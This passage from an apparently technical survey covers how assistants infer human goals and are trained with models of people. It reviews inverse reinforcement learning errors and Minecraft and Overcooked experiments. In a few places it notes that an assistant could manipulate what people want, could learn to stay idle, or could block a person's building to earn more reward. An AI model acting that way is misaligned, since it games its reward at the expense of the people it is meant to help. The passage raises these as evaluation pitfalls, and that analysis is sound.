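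Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that the distance between two sets of reward numbers is a poor guide to whether it is safe to act on one instead of the other. Doubling every reward can change the numbers a lot without changing any preference. Two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together, yet they rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward and don't establish how often log-concavity holds. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two sets of rewards rank all policies in the same order.

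By this measure, arbitrarily small errors in the action probabilities can lead to errors in the inferred reward arbitrarily close to 1. This holds for Boltzmann rationality and every other model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward. For example, someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee might choose tea 51 percent of the time, and someone who slightly prefers coffee might choose tea 49 percent of the time. They behave almost identically but want opposite things. Confusing them does little harm if neither cares much. But nearly random choices can also come from a person who cares a lot and acts erratically, and then the mistake is serious.

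A wrong value of $\beta$ does no harm here, because it only rescales the inferred reward. A slightly wrong discount factor $\gamma$, the number that makes later rewards count for less, can do a lot of harm. Suppose a function $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ doesn't change the behavior of a person with discount factor $\gamma$, because the additions cancel along the way. No recording of that person's behavior can therefore rule them out. If the model assumes 0.99 and the true value is 0.98, $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ is left over at every step. With $\Phi$ equal to 1,000 in the kitchen and zero elsewhere, the assistant could conclude that each step that ends in the kitchen is worth an extra 10 points. Skalse and Abate prove that for any error in $\gamma$, however small, the inferred reward can be nearly unrelated to the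 true one. The same holds for errors about how actions change the environment.

This disagreement is partly about how many rewards the assistant considers. The Lunar Lander experiments had only one unknown number, so the assistant could not infer a bonus of 1,000 in the kitchen. Skalse and Abate's results on $\gamma$ allow any reward function, and they note that restricting the possibilities may avoid the problem if the true reward is still among them. Inferring which of a few known destinations a person wants is therefore much safer than inferring their values without any such restriction.

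Some newer work also depends on assumptions that limit how people can go wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the person acts exactly as someone with a slightly different reward would. The inferred reward then works in new environments about as well as the person does, apart from ordinary estimation error. The assumption covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the objective, but it may not cover the detour, because the reward that best explains a right turn may be far from the true one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people whose policy changes as they learn, a case missing from the earlier work on modeling human error that it reviews.

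### Tests with known goals

An evaluator can test goal inference directly by giving people a goal, recording what they do, hiding the goal from the system and scoring what it infers. Suppose the evaluator sends half the participants to the kitchen and half to the mail room for five mornings. As the habit model assumes, 80 percent of participants always take the shorter way and 20 percent always take the longer one. The assistant can also fetch something from the room it expects the person to visit, which gains 1 point if it is right and loses 5 if it is wrong. As with opening a door early, fetching raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above 5/6.

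| | Random-error model | Habit model | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable goal is correct | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Log loss on the goal | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average points from fetching | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Log loss on the goal distinguishes the two models, but the share of correct goals does not. By log loss, the random-error model does worse than guessing, because it assigns 99.9 percent probability to one goal every time and is wrong in one case out of five. The points show how much harm this overconfidence does.

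The evaluator should score the inference at the moments when the assistant has to act, because every model gets the goal right once the person walks into the kitchen. The recordings should come from real people, since a model tested on behavior it simulated itself automatically has the right assumptions about that behavior. Including some goals that are not on the system's list would also show whether it stays unsure or confidently picks a wrong one.

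Simulations are still useful for showing how a particular bias distorts the result. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated drivers with limited attention, then applied standard reward inference to their behavior, allowing it to infer a bonus for driving over ice. The true reward contained no such bonus, so any inferred bonus would be an error. Among experiments with people, the Lunar Lander games come close to a test with known goals, although the inference used a clone of the players. The Minecraft experiments, which use hidden blueprints, also have the right structure for such a test.

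Outside an experiment, people choose their own goals, pursue several at once and change their minds, and evaluators have no record of their true goals to check the model's inferences against. Asking people afterwards only partly solves this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say they value, and that some people change their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

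An assistant can also change what people want, or seem to want. If it shows someone a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product, treating the purchase as a free choice would lead to the inference that they like the product. A test with a fixed, assigned goal can't detect this.

When an evaluator tells someone to go to the kitchen, the evaluator also assumes that the person is trying to get there rather than avoid it, which rules out the opposite reward in advance. A good score therefore shows that the model captures how people pursue goals they accept from someone else. Applying the model to people's own goals requires the further assumption that they pursue those goals with the same habits and mistakes.

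## Training an assistant on each candidate model

The direct way to find out which of several human models will produce the most helpful assistant is to train an assistant with each model and compare the assistants. This takes far more computing than scoring each model's predictions, and it adds a source of error, because a good human model can still lead to a bad assistant if the training goes wrong.

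### The procedure

Only the human model should change from one assistant to the next. The task, learning algorithm, network, amount of training and tuning effort should stay the same. If a developer tunes the settings for the assistant trained on one model and then reuses them for the others, the comparison favors that model.

Training also depends on random numbers, which are generated from a starting value called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce assistants of different quality, so each human model needs several runs. Suppose the number of actions an assistant saves its partner varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10. With one run per model, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 14, so a gap of 20 actions could easily be luck. With five runs per model, the standard error falls to about 6.3. Testing each assistant for more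 episodes gives a more exact score for that assistant, but doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

Each assistant then works with every human model, including the one it trained with. Eight models and five seeds make 40 assistants and 320 pairings, which is feasible in simulation but impractical with people. The results form a table with a row for each training model and a column for each test partner. Each column compares assistants that had the same partner, and each row shows whether assistants trained with one model work well with many kinds of partner or only with that model. Laidlaw and Dragan tested their Overcooked assistants with a single human proxy, so their results fill only one column and don't show how the assistants perform with other partners.

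Scores in different columns aren't directly comparable, because some partners are more skilled than others. Two reference points help. Let $J_{ij}$ be the average return when an assistant trained with model $i$ works with model $j$, and let $J_{0j}$ be the return when model $j$ works alone. An assistant that scores below $J_{0j}$ is getting in the way. The other reference point is $J_{jj}$, the score of the assistant that trained with the same model it is now working with. If training were perfect, no assistant could beat it. The share of the possible help that an assistant provides is then

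$$\frac{J_{ij} - J_{0j}}{J_{jj} - J_{0j}}$$

If a partner earns 60 points alone, 100 with its own assistant and 90 with another model's assistant, the other assistant provides 75 percent of the possible help. The ratio is unreliable when a partner gains little from any assistant, because the numerator and denominator are then both small and noisy. In a kitchen like Forced Coordination, where a lone cook can't serve any soup, the score for working alone is also a very low baseline.

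### A house that only the person can see

Laidlaw and colleagues made this kind of comparison in Minecraft, where the assistant has to work out the blueprint from what the person builds. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. At each step, a player can do nothing, move one cell, place a block or break one. There are over 20,000 actions, counting every location and kind of block, though most are impossible at any given moment. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal and loses one for each incorrect one, whichever player does it. The blueprints came from houses that people had built for an earlier study, and the researchers kept separate sets for training and testing.

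The learning algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating possible continuations, so it needs rules that specify what each move leads to and how many points it earns. An assistant in this task has no such rules, because the next state depends on what the person does and the points depend on the blueprint, which the assistant can't see.

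AssistanceZero fills both gaps with a neural network that has a memory of the episode so far. Like AlphaZero's network, it estimates which actions are promising for the assistant and how many points are still to come. It also predicts the person's next action and the contents of each cell in the blueprint. The search uses these predictions. After each batch of episodes, the network trains on what the human model did, what the blueprint contained and which actions the search rated highest.

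Suppose the network predicts a 70 percent chance that the blueprint has stone in a currently empty cell, and a 30 percent chance that the cell should stay empty. Placing stone there earns $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points on average. If the chance of stone is only 40 percent, placing it loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to wait and watch.

### Eight models of the builder

Laidlaw and colleagues trained three behavior clones on the five builders' 18 episodes described earlier, one on the episodes without help, one on those with help and one on all 18. They then added search to each clone to make three piKL models. The last two models used no human data and learned to build by maximizing reward. One learned with AlphaZero and the other with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, plus a bonus for acting randomly that makes it approximate Boltzmann rationality.

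| Human model | Log loss, person alone | Log loss, person with help | House built in 10 min | House built in 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, episodes alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, episodes with help | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all episodes | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, episodes alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
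| piKL, episodes with help | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The clone trained on all the episodes was the best predictor. Its log loss of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15 percent for the person's action, compared with 14 percent for the matching piKL model. For the PPO model, the typical probability was about five in a million, which is lower than if it had spread the probability evenly over all 20,000 actions. The PPO model must therefore have been confidently wrong much of the time.

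The ranking changes when the models build on their own. In ten minutes, the best-predicting clone finished 41 percent of the house, about half as much as people did, while its piKL version finished 75 percent. This is partly due to the tuning of a search setting that controls how closely a piKL model sticks to its clone. The model had a log loss of 1.91 on people building alone and finished 65 percent of the house in ten minutes at one value, compared with 2.28 and 82 percent at another. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a value in between because it predicted fairly well and built at about the human rate, so the match in speed isn't independent evidence that piKL resembles people.

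Scoring piKL also required a correction because its search gives zero probability to any action it never tries. The researchers used an approximation that gives every action some probability, both to score the models and to train assistants with them.

The piKL model's predictions are worse by a larger margin when people have help (2.20 against 1.99) than when they build alone (1.98 against 1.89), probably because its search plans as if the other player will do nothing. A person with a good helper might leave half a wall for the helper to finish, but a model that plans alone would tend to finish the wall itself. An assistant trained with such a model would get little practice with people who rely on its help.

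### Every assistant with every model

Laidlaw and colleagues used AssistanceZero to train an assistant with each of the eight human models, then tested each assistant with every model for 100 episodes. They reported how much of the house the assistant and human model finished together and how many blocks the human model placed or broke, rather than the return. Reducing the human model's work counts as help only if the two still finish as much of the house.

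This part of Laidlaw and colleagues' results shows the average number of blocks the human model placed or broke. The clone and the piKL model are the versions that used all 18 episodes.

| Assistant trained with | Tested with PPO | Tested with AlphaZero | Tested with clone | Tested with piKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 389 | 519 | 200 | 250 |
| PPO | 401 | 368 | 191 | 230 |
| AlphaZero | 434 | 346 | 192 | 215 |
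| Clone | 529 | 357 | 166 | 204 |
| piKL | 450 | 352 | 159 | 183 |

In the piKL column, the piKL-trained assistant saved its partner 67 actions and the clone-trained assistant saved 46, or 69 percent as many. These pairs finished between 90 and 93 percent of the house in every case, so the difference in actions fairly measures help. In the clone column, the piKL-trained assistant left its partner 159 actions to take and the clone-trained assistant left 166, but the pairs finished 78 and 80 percent of the house, respectively. With 100 episodes each, the margin of error on each count is roughly 10 actions, so the two assistants are tied in this column.

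The other versions of the clone and the piKL model show the same pattern. When the partner was one of the three piKL models, assistants trained with piKL left it an average of 182 actions to do, compared with 202 for assistants trained with clones. When the partner was a clone, the averages were 165 and 163. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the piKL models seem to produce the best assistants, but their advantage comes from tests with other piKL models. It is still a reason to prefer piKL, because assistants trained with it would leave people about 20 fewer actions per house if people respond like piKL models, and only about 2 more if they respond like clones.

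The models that only maximize reward were the worst to train with. The assistant trained with PPO saved the three clones an average of one action and the three piKL models an average of 16. When the PPO model was the test partner, every assistant increased the number of actions the model took, from 389 alone to between 401 and 537. The PPO model finishes 96 percent of a house in five minutes, which leaves an assistant little time to work out the blueprint. The model also has to remove any block the assistant gets wrong.

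A simple average over the eight columns would give this partner as much weight as the ones that build like people. It's better to decide which columns count before looking at the results. The eight columns also provide less evidence than eight independent tests would, because each piKL model contains one of the clones, the clone trained on all the episodes shares data with the other two, and all six models depend on the same five people. Laidlaw and colleagues don't mention repeating the training with different seeds, so some of the differences between assistants could be due to chance.

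### The study with people

Sixteen people then built houses with the assistant trained on the piKL model that used all 18 episodes. Each participant received a different house, which none of the assistants had seen. They built it once alone for practice and then four more times: alone, with the piKL-trained assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced Minecraft player. The researchers balanced the order of the four conditions across participants so that practice would not favor any of them. They didn't tell participants which assistant they had, or even whether the three assistants differed.

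The imitation-trained assistant's training was meant to resemble how developers train language models. Its network, which did not see the blueprint, first learned to predict a clone's actions in 10,000 simulated episodes. It then learned from recordings of the experienced player helping people, and the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to improve its performance. In simulation, the assistant still made almost no difference. The piKL model needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitation-trained assistant and 179 with the piKL-trained one.

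The results with people were similar. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the piKL-trained assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0 (90 percent confidence intervals of ±0.3 to ±0.5). They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the piKL-trained assistant than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). Laidlaw and colleagues divided each person's block count by their count when building alone, which removes much of the difference in skill between participants. Participants liked how the piKL-trained assistant responded to corrections, and they said the imitation-trained one was no help at all.

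This is good evidence that an assistant trained entirely with a human model can help real people. It doesn't show that piKL was the best model to train with, because people never worked with an assistant trained on any of the other seven. The imitation-trained assistant learned in a completely different way, from only nine episodes of expert help, so its poor rating is weak evidence about clones as training partners. The ranking of human models therefore comes entirely from tests with other models, several of which were built the same way.

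Adding the clone-trained assistant to the study would have tested the ranking directly. If people respond to assistants as the piKL models do, they should need about 20 fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than with the clone-trained one. If they respond as the clones do, they should need about the same number with either. Twenty actions is only about 8 percent of the number the piKL model needs to build a house alone, so sixteen participants might be too few to detect the difference.

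### When the training is at fault

Before they compared human models, Laidlaw and colleagues compared learning algorithms. They kept the human model fixed, using the clone trained on all the episodes, and trained assistants with it in several ways:

| Assistant | House finished | Clone's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
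| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Someone who had tried only PPO might have decided that the clone was useless as a training partner. The researchers tried 21 variations of PPO, and the worst of them undid so much correct work that its contribution was minus 14 percent. (PPO's training covered about 4.9 million steps and AssistanceZero's about 8.2 million, with a search before every action, so the comparison doesn't prove that PPO could never learn the task.)

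The first scores to check for this problem are those each assistant gets with the human model it was trained on. If an assistant does well with that model and badly with others, the model is probably the cause. If it does badly with that model too, the training may have failed. An assistant that does nothing should score about as well as no assistant, so a trained assistant that scores clearly below that level could have improved by learning to do nothing. Another warning sign is a diagonal score that isn't the highest in its column, as in Jiang and colleagues' highway experiment.

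Failure to use memory is a common cause. In Minecraft, the person's earlier actions are the main evidence about the blueprint, so an assistant with memory should do much better than one without, but PPO did slightly worse with memory. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed memory from AssistanceZero, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 25 percent to about zero. The earlier actions clearly contained useful information, which PPO had failed to learn how to use.

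A developer can check for this by training each assistant with and without memory. If the scores are the same in a task where the past obviously matters, the algorithm is probably the problem. The check is easier to interpret when the simulated partner has a simple habit, such as always going left around an obstacle, because an assistant that can't learn to anticipate that partner is unlikely to learn subtler habits. Laidlaw and Dragan had this problem with the Boltzmann policy distribution, and training became more stable when they gave the assistant the internal state of a network that had already learned to predict the partner.

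It also helps to train an assistant that can see the goal. PPO learned to build houses easily when it knew the blueprint, which suggests that it had trouble working out the blueprint rather than moving and placing blocks. If an assistant that knows the goal still can't help, either the algorithm can't handle the task or the partner leaves nothing useful to do.

A competent partner can hide a training failure. The piKL model finishes 90 percent of the house alone. Paired with the imitation-trained assistant, it still finished 90 percent, and with the AssistanceZero assistant the pair finished 93 percent. The two assistants look almost equally good if judged by the finished house, but the imitation-trained assistant built 3 percent of it and the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 percent. Training can produce an assistant that builds little because an assistant that has no information about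 the blueprint mostly places blocks wrongly and loses points. Laidlaw and colleagues think these early losses led PPO to build little or nothing while its partner kept earning points for both.

To detect an idle assistant, the evaluator should replace it with one that does nothing and see whether the score changes. The evaluator should report the partner's workload and the assistant's contribution alongside the joint score. Tests with a slower partner, or one that leaves part of the house unfinished, are also useful because they give the assistant more to do.

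Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made the PPO assistants a little more active. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. Even if training uses this reward, the test should use the reward that the person and the assistant share.

The most thorough check is to repeat the comparison of human models using a second learning algorithm. If the order of the models changes, the original ranking depended on which models the first algorithm could learn from, and a developer who plans to use a different algorithm shouldn't rely on that ranking.

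## Comparing against assistants trained without human data

Carroll and colleagues' assistants did better with people when they trained with behavior clones than when they trained by self-play, but this may be because the clones were erratic rather than because they resembled people. A clone trained on a few human games hesitates, gets stuck and makes odd moves, so an assistant that trains with it meets many situations that never come up with a skilled copy of itself. The assistant may have learned only to keep working when things go wrong, which any sufficiently erratic partner could have taught it.

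Developers would benefit from finding out which explanation is right before they pay for better human models. If likeness to humans matters, more recordings and a lower log loss should lead to better assistants. If only robustness matters, a developer can generate varied partners by computer and needs no recordings.

### A partner as random as a person

Self-play alone is a poor control because a clone acts both more like a human and more randomly than a self-play partner. A better control is a self-play agent with some of its actions replaced by random ones, so that it matches the clone's randomness without its human habits. Suppose the agent always takes one preferred action, and the clone's action probabilities have an average entropy of 1.17. If the agent instead picks one of Overcooked's six actions at random on 40 percent of steps, its preferred action has a probability of 67 percent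 and each of the others about 7 percent, which also gives an entropy of 1.17. *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) uses a similar mixture for training, combining the assistant's own policy with a random one.

Both assistants then play with real people. If the assistant trained with the clone does better than the one trained with the noisy agent, the clone's likeness to people matters. If they do equally well and both beat the assistant trained through self-play, robustness is enough to explain the improvement.

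The evaluator may also want the control partner to serve as many soups as people do and to do nothing as often, since random actions don't reproduce people's long pauses. But each matched feature makes the control partner more human, so a tie shows only that those features are enough.

### Varied situations without varied partners

Another control keeps self-play and changes only the training situations. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) first uses a small guessing game to show why this might work. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. This lights a numbered bulb, whose number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Ten pairs trained by self-play did well, but did badly when they swapped partners, because each pair had settled on particular buttons and its Bob had not seen the other bulbs. A Bob trained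 with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed perfectly with all ten Alices.

A random Alice behaves nothing like a person, but she is a good training partner for Bob because every button reveals the animal. If Alice had to invent a code by choosing the bulb, her random choices would carry no information about the animal, and Bob would learn to ignore them.

Gessler and colleagues then trained ten self-play agents in each Overcooked kitchen and paired them with each other, a test called cross-play. They trained ten more the same way, each playing only with copies of itself, but started episodes from situations saved from games between different agents.

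| Kitchen | Standard: with a copy | Standard: with others | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

They conclude that most failures with new partners in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap between the two kinds of partner shrank from 61 points to 8, but a gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring. The agents there also improved when paired with copies of themselves, so some of the gain came from generally better training.

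The test is limited because no people took part, and agents that learn by the same algorithm may share habits that people lack. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents coordinate almost perfectly with each other. But when Gessler and colleagues tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, a person could bring them to a halt by leaving plates on several counters. Some stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. The released agents included some trained with a human model, so human data had not made those agents robust either.

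### Fictitious Co-Play

The best-known method of training with varied partners is Fictitious Co-Play, from Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. Save copies of each agent, called checkpoints, during training. Keep the untrained agent, the checkpoint that scores closest to half the final reward, and the finished agent, which gives 96 partners.
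2. Freeze these partners and train one assistant with them, drawing a partner at random for each episode.

The seeds provide different conventions, such as which way to go around a counter. The checkpoints provide different levels of skill at no extra training cost. Because the partners are frozen, the assistant has to adapt to them. If $D$ is the distribution of partners, training looks for the assistant policy $\pi_R$ that maximizes

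$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim D}\left[J(\pi, \pi_R)\right]$$

With a single human model, $D$ contains one partner, and the assistant is a best response to it. Here it contains 96.

Training with weak partners mattered most. The assistant delivered 10.6 soups per game with a human proxy, but only 4.7 if it had trained with finished agents alone. Reducing the number of self-play agents from 32 to 4 while keeping their checkpoints, saved earlier in training, lowered the score only to 8.4, so 12 partners of mixed skill were much better to train with than 32 experts. Varying the partners' network designs helped only when there were no checkpoints.

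Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens, with partners in random order, and after every two games stated which partner they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play assistant delivered significantly more soups on average than teams with assistants trained by self-play, with a behavior clone, or in a population whose members all learned together (p < 0.001 for each). In every kitchen, they did at least as well as the other teams. People also preferred this assistant to the one trained with a behavior clone, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.047).

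This is strong evidence that a good assistant doesn't need human data. It is weaker evidence that a training partner's likeness to people doesn't matter, because the clone-trained assistant trained with one partner and the other trained with 96. The clone had also learned from only half of the five games recorded per kitchen. A fairer comparison would train an assistant with many clones of different people.

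The checkpoints may help because they resemble people. Strouse and colleagues observed that people rarely moved. An assistant trained only with expert partners gets no practice with a partner who stands still, but weak checkpoints, like clones, provide that practice.

### Generative partner models

Ninety-six partners may be too few for a task with many possible strategies. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed pool with a model that can generate unlimited new partners. One neural network converts a recorded episode into 16 numbers that summarize the player's style. Another uses those numbers and the player's history to predict the next action. Training keeps the summaries close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so drawing 16 random numbers from that distribution gives a plausible new partner. The assistant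 trains with a newly drawn partner in each episode.

The recordings can come from artificial agents, people or both. Liang and colleagues used both. They trained the model on 100,000 games between artificial agents, adjusted it using a small number of human games, and sampled new partners with styles close to the human average.

They tested nine assistants with 80 people recruited online, in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen called Multi-strategy Counter. It has both onions and tomatoes, and one wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table gives the average scores of seven of the assistants when they played with people. The maximum-entropy population is a set of self-play agents that earn a bonus for behaving differently from each other.

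| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26 | 34 |
| Generative model of that population | 58 | 65 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 64 |
| Generative model of that population | 81 | 88 |
| Behavior clone | 54 | 85 |
| Generative model of human games | 60 | 78 |
| Generative model of the maximum-entropy population, adapted to human games | 91 | 93 |

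The clone beat the Fictitious Co-Play population in both kitchens, the opposite of Strouse and colleagues' result. Liang and colleagues used only 8 self-play agents instead of 32, but this probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since the same change reduced the deliveries Strouse and colleagues' assistant made with a proxy by only 14 percent. The two groups also used different learning algorithms and gave their agents different views of the kitchen. A population-based method can evidently do well in one implementation and badly in another, so one weak population doesn't show that human data is necessary.

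The artificial maximum-entropy population was 22 points better than the clone in the Counter Circuit kitchen, but 21 points worse in Multi-strategy Counter. The clone may have done better there because people who can choose between two soups share expectations about which to make. But the generative model of the artificial population scored 88 in that kitchen without human data, about the same as the clone, so broader coverage may make up for missing those expectations.

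The best test of what human data adds is to compare the generative model of the maximum-entropy population before and after adapting it to human games. The adapted version led by 10 points in Counter Circuit and by 5 in Multi-strategy Counter, or about 2.8 and 1.2 standard errors based on the reported values. The adapted model's lead over the plain clone in Multi-strategy Counter was not significant either (p = 0.43). The before-and-after comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the listed settings give 150 million training steps to assistants that used human data and 100 million to the others.

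The standard errors look too small. If each soup is worth 20 points, scores that average 26.24 must have a standard deviation of at least 9.3. The reported standard error of 0.96 would then require more than 90 games. But if each of the 80 participants played once with each assistant, each assistant played at most 80 games across both kitchens.

A generative model also can't make up for a strategy that is missing from its data. Liang and colleagues tried a third artificial population, whose agents never learned to use tomatoes in Multi-strategy Counter. An assistant trained with these agents scored 27 there, and one trained with a generative model of that population scored 35.

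Even when the model covers the right strategies, sampling from it at random may rarely produce the partners an assistant most needs to practice with. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) trains an adversary to search the generative model for partners that expose the assistant's weaknesses. The adversary can only choose partners the model can produce, which is meant to stop it from choosing saboteurs. The study reports better results than earlier methods in Overcooked, including with real people.

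### New partners in new kitchens

These assistants had trained in the same kitchens where they would later play with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both partners and kitchens. They trained self-play agents across computer-generated kitchens, then trained an assistant with six of these agents and their checkpoints, again across many kitchens. They also trained the assistant to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on its partner's actions.

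In a simpler task, two players had to reach the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions did well with new positions. When the partner was also new, they scored about half as much as the assistant trained with varied partners, so varying the environment was not enough by itself.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a study in which 73 people each played one game with each of six assistants, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Their assistant had the highest average score in both kitchens, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. The result is more impressive because four of the other five assistants had trained in the test kitchen, which theirs had never seen. None of the six had trained on human data, so the study can't show whether such data would have helped.

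It also does not show that more diversity is always better. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agents in each population disagreed about what to do in the same situation. Their own population scored 0.299, slightly below Fictitious Co-Play's 0.309 and well below the 0.429 of the most varied population, whose assistant did worse than theirs. Part of their assistant's advantage came from the prediction task, since removing it lowered cross-play scores. The assistant could predict people's movements better than chance although it had never trained on recordings of people, so an assistant trained without a human model can still learn one.

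### When recordings are scarce

Training an assistant with a bad human model can be worse than training it without one. Yang and colleagues trained a behavior clone on a small set of games spread over 40 kitchens. When paired with itself in five new kitchens, the clone never delivered a soup, and an assistant trained with it did worse than a self-play agent.

Their solution, the optimal behavior prior, uses artificial play to reduce the amount of human data needed. They first train an agent by self-play across many kitchens, then use its network as the starting point for the clone. The clone can already make soup, so it only has to learn from the recordings how people differ from a near-perfect player. Predictive fit hardly changed, with a log loss of 1.60 for the ordinary clone and 1.70 for the new one, or 1.61 if only the last layer of the network was retrained. The ordinary clone had kept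 its loss low by giving too much probability to waiting. The new clones could deliver soups, and assistants trained with them scored highest in almost all the new kitchens, though sometimes by small margins.

All the people in this experiment were simulated. The main simulated person headed efficiently for the next task but did nothing on half of all steps. This behavior suits a method that starts from near-perfect play. Two other simulated people gave similar results in preliminary tests. Yang and colleagues argue that human data will still be necessary when an assistant has to anticipate the particular ways people fall short.

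Conventions are another reason to collect human data. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens where some information is hidden, such as which recipe to cook, and found that practice in varied situations no longer solved the coordination problem. If people already share a convention for passing on such information, recordings can reveal it, while artificial partners would have to find it by chance. The five original kitchens contain no hidden information, so they tend to favor training with broad coverage.

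The result of the comparison can also depend on what is measured. In Strouse and colleagues' study, the clone-trained assistant and the one from the jointly trained population delivered about as many soups, but people clearly preferred the clone-trained one (p = 0.003). An evaluator who looked only at deliveries would have missed what may be a benefit of human data.

None of the three main studies with people included a partner that matched the clone's randomness. Liang and colleagues' model could be used to add one. An evaluator could train one assistant with partners drawn from around the average human style and another with partners drawn from an equally wide region elsewhere. The evaluator would choose the second region so that its partners were about as skilled and random as those in the first. If the first assistant did better with people, variety alone could not explain the difference.

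## Testing with a model that stands in for people

Developers can't afford to run games with real people for every comparison they want to make. Zhang and colleagues paid 73 people 11 dollars each to play one short game with each of six Overcooked assistants, which came to about 800 dollars for 438 games. At that rate, 100 games with each of 40 assistants would cost about 7,300 dollars, and the developer would have to pay again after every change to the training.

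A human proxy can take the person's place and play thousands of games without getting tired or bored, and other teams can repeat the test exactly. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, calls proxies the most widely used partners for such tests.

Playing more games only makes the average score with the proxy more precise. If scores vary between games with a standard deviation of 40 points, 1,000 games give a standard error of about 1.3 points. The standard error doesn't measure how different the score would be with people.

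### The first Overcooked proxies

The practice goes back to Carroll and colleagues. They recruited pairs of players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and discarded games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They built the clone used to train the assistant from a random half of these games and the proxy from the other half.

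Each clone therefore learned from only about eight games. The researchers trained five versions of each and picked one by hand, so that the proxy scored slightly higher than the training partner. They thought this was more realistic because clones usually play worse than the people they imitate.

The researchers tested several assistants with the proxy in games of 400 steps. One had trained by self-play, one in a population of three agents that learned together, and one with the first clone. They also tested the first clone itself as an assistant. In four of the five kitchens, the clone-trained assistant started with self-play and switched gradually to the clone, because assistants that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let the clone do all the work. The researchers also trained an assistant with the proxy itself to estimate roughly the best possible score with that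 partner.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with their usual partners, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the clone's score. The assistant trained with the clone did much better and came closer to the reference score. It still fell short because the clone differed from the proxy. The shortfall is probably larger with a real person, since Carroll and colleagues say their clone was very likely closer to the proxy than to a person.

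### The comparison with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people. Each person played in all five kitchens with one of three types of assistant: trained by self-play, trained in a population, or trained with the clone. The clone-trained assistant scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two.

The three types of assistant differed significantly overall (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). An F value compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and averages about 1 if the groups don't really differ. The clone-trained assistant beat the self-play assistant (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01). These p-values are probably somewhat too small, because the 224 degrees of freedom imply that the analysis counted each game as a separate observation, although each person played up to five.

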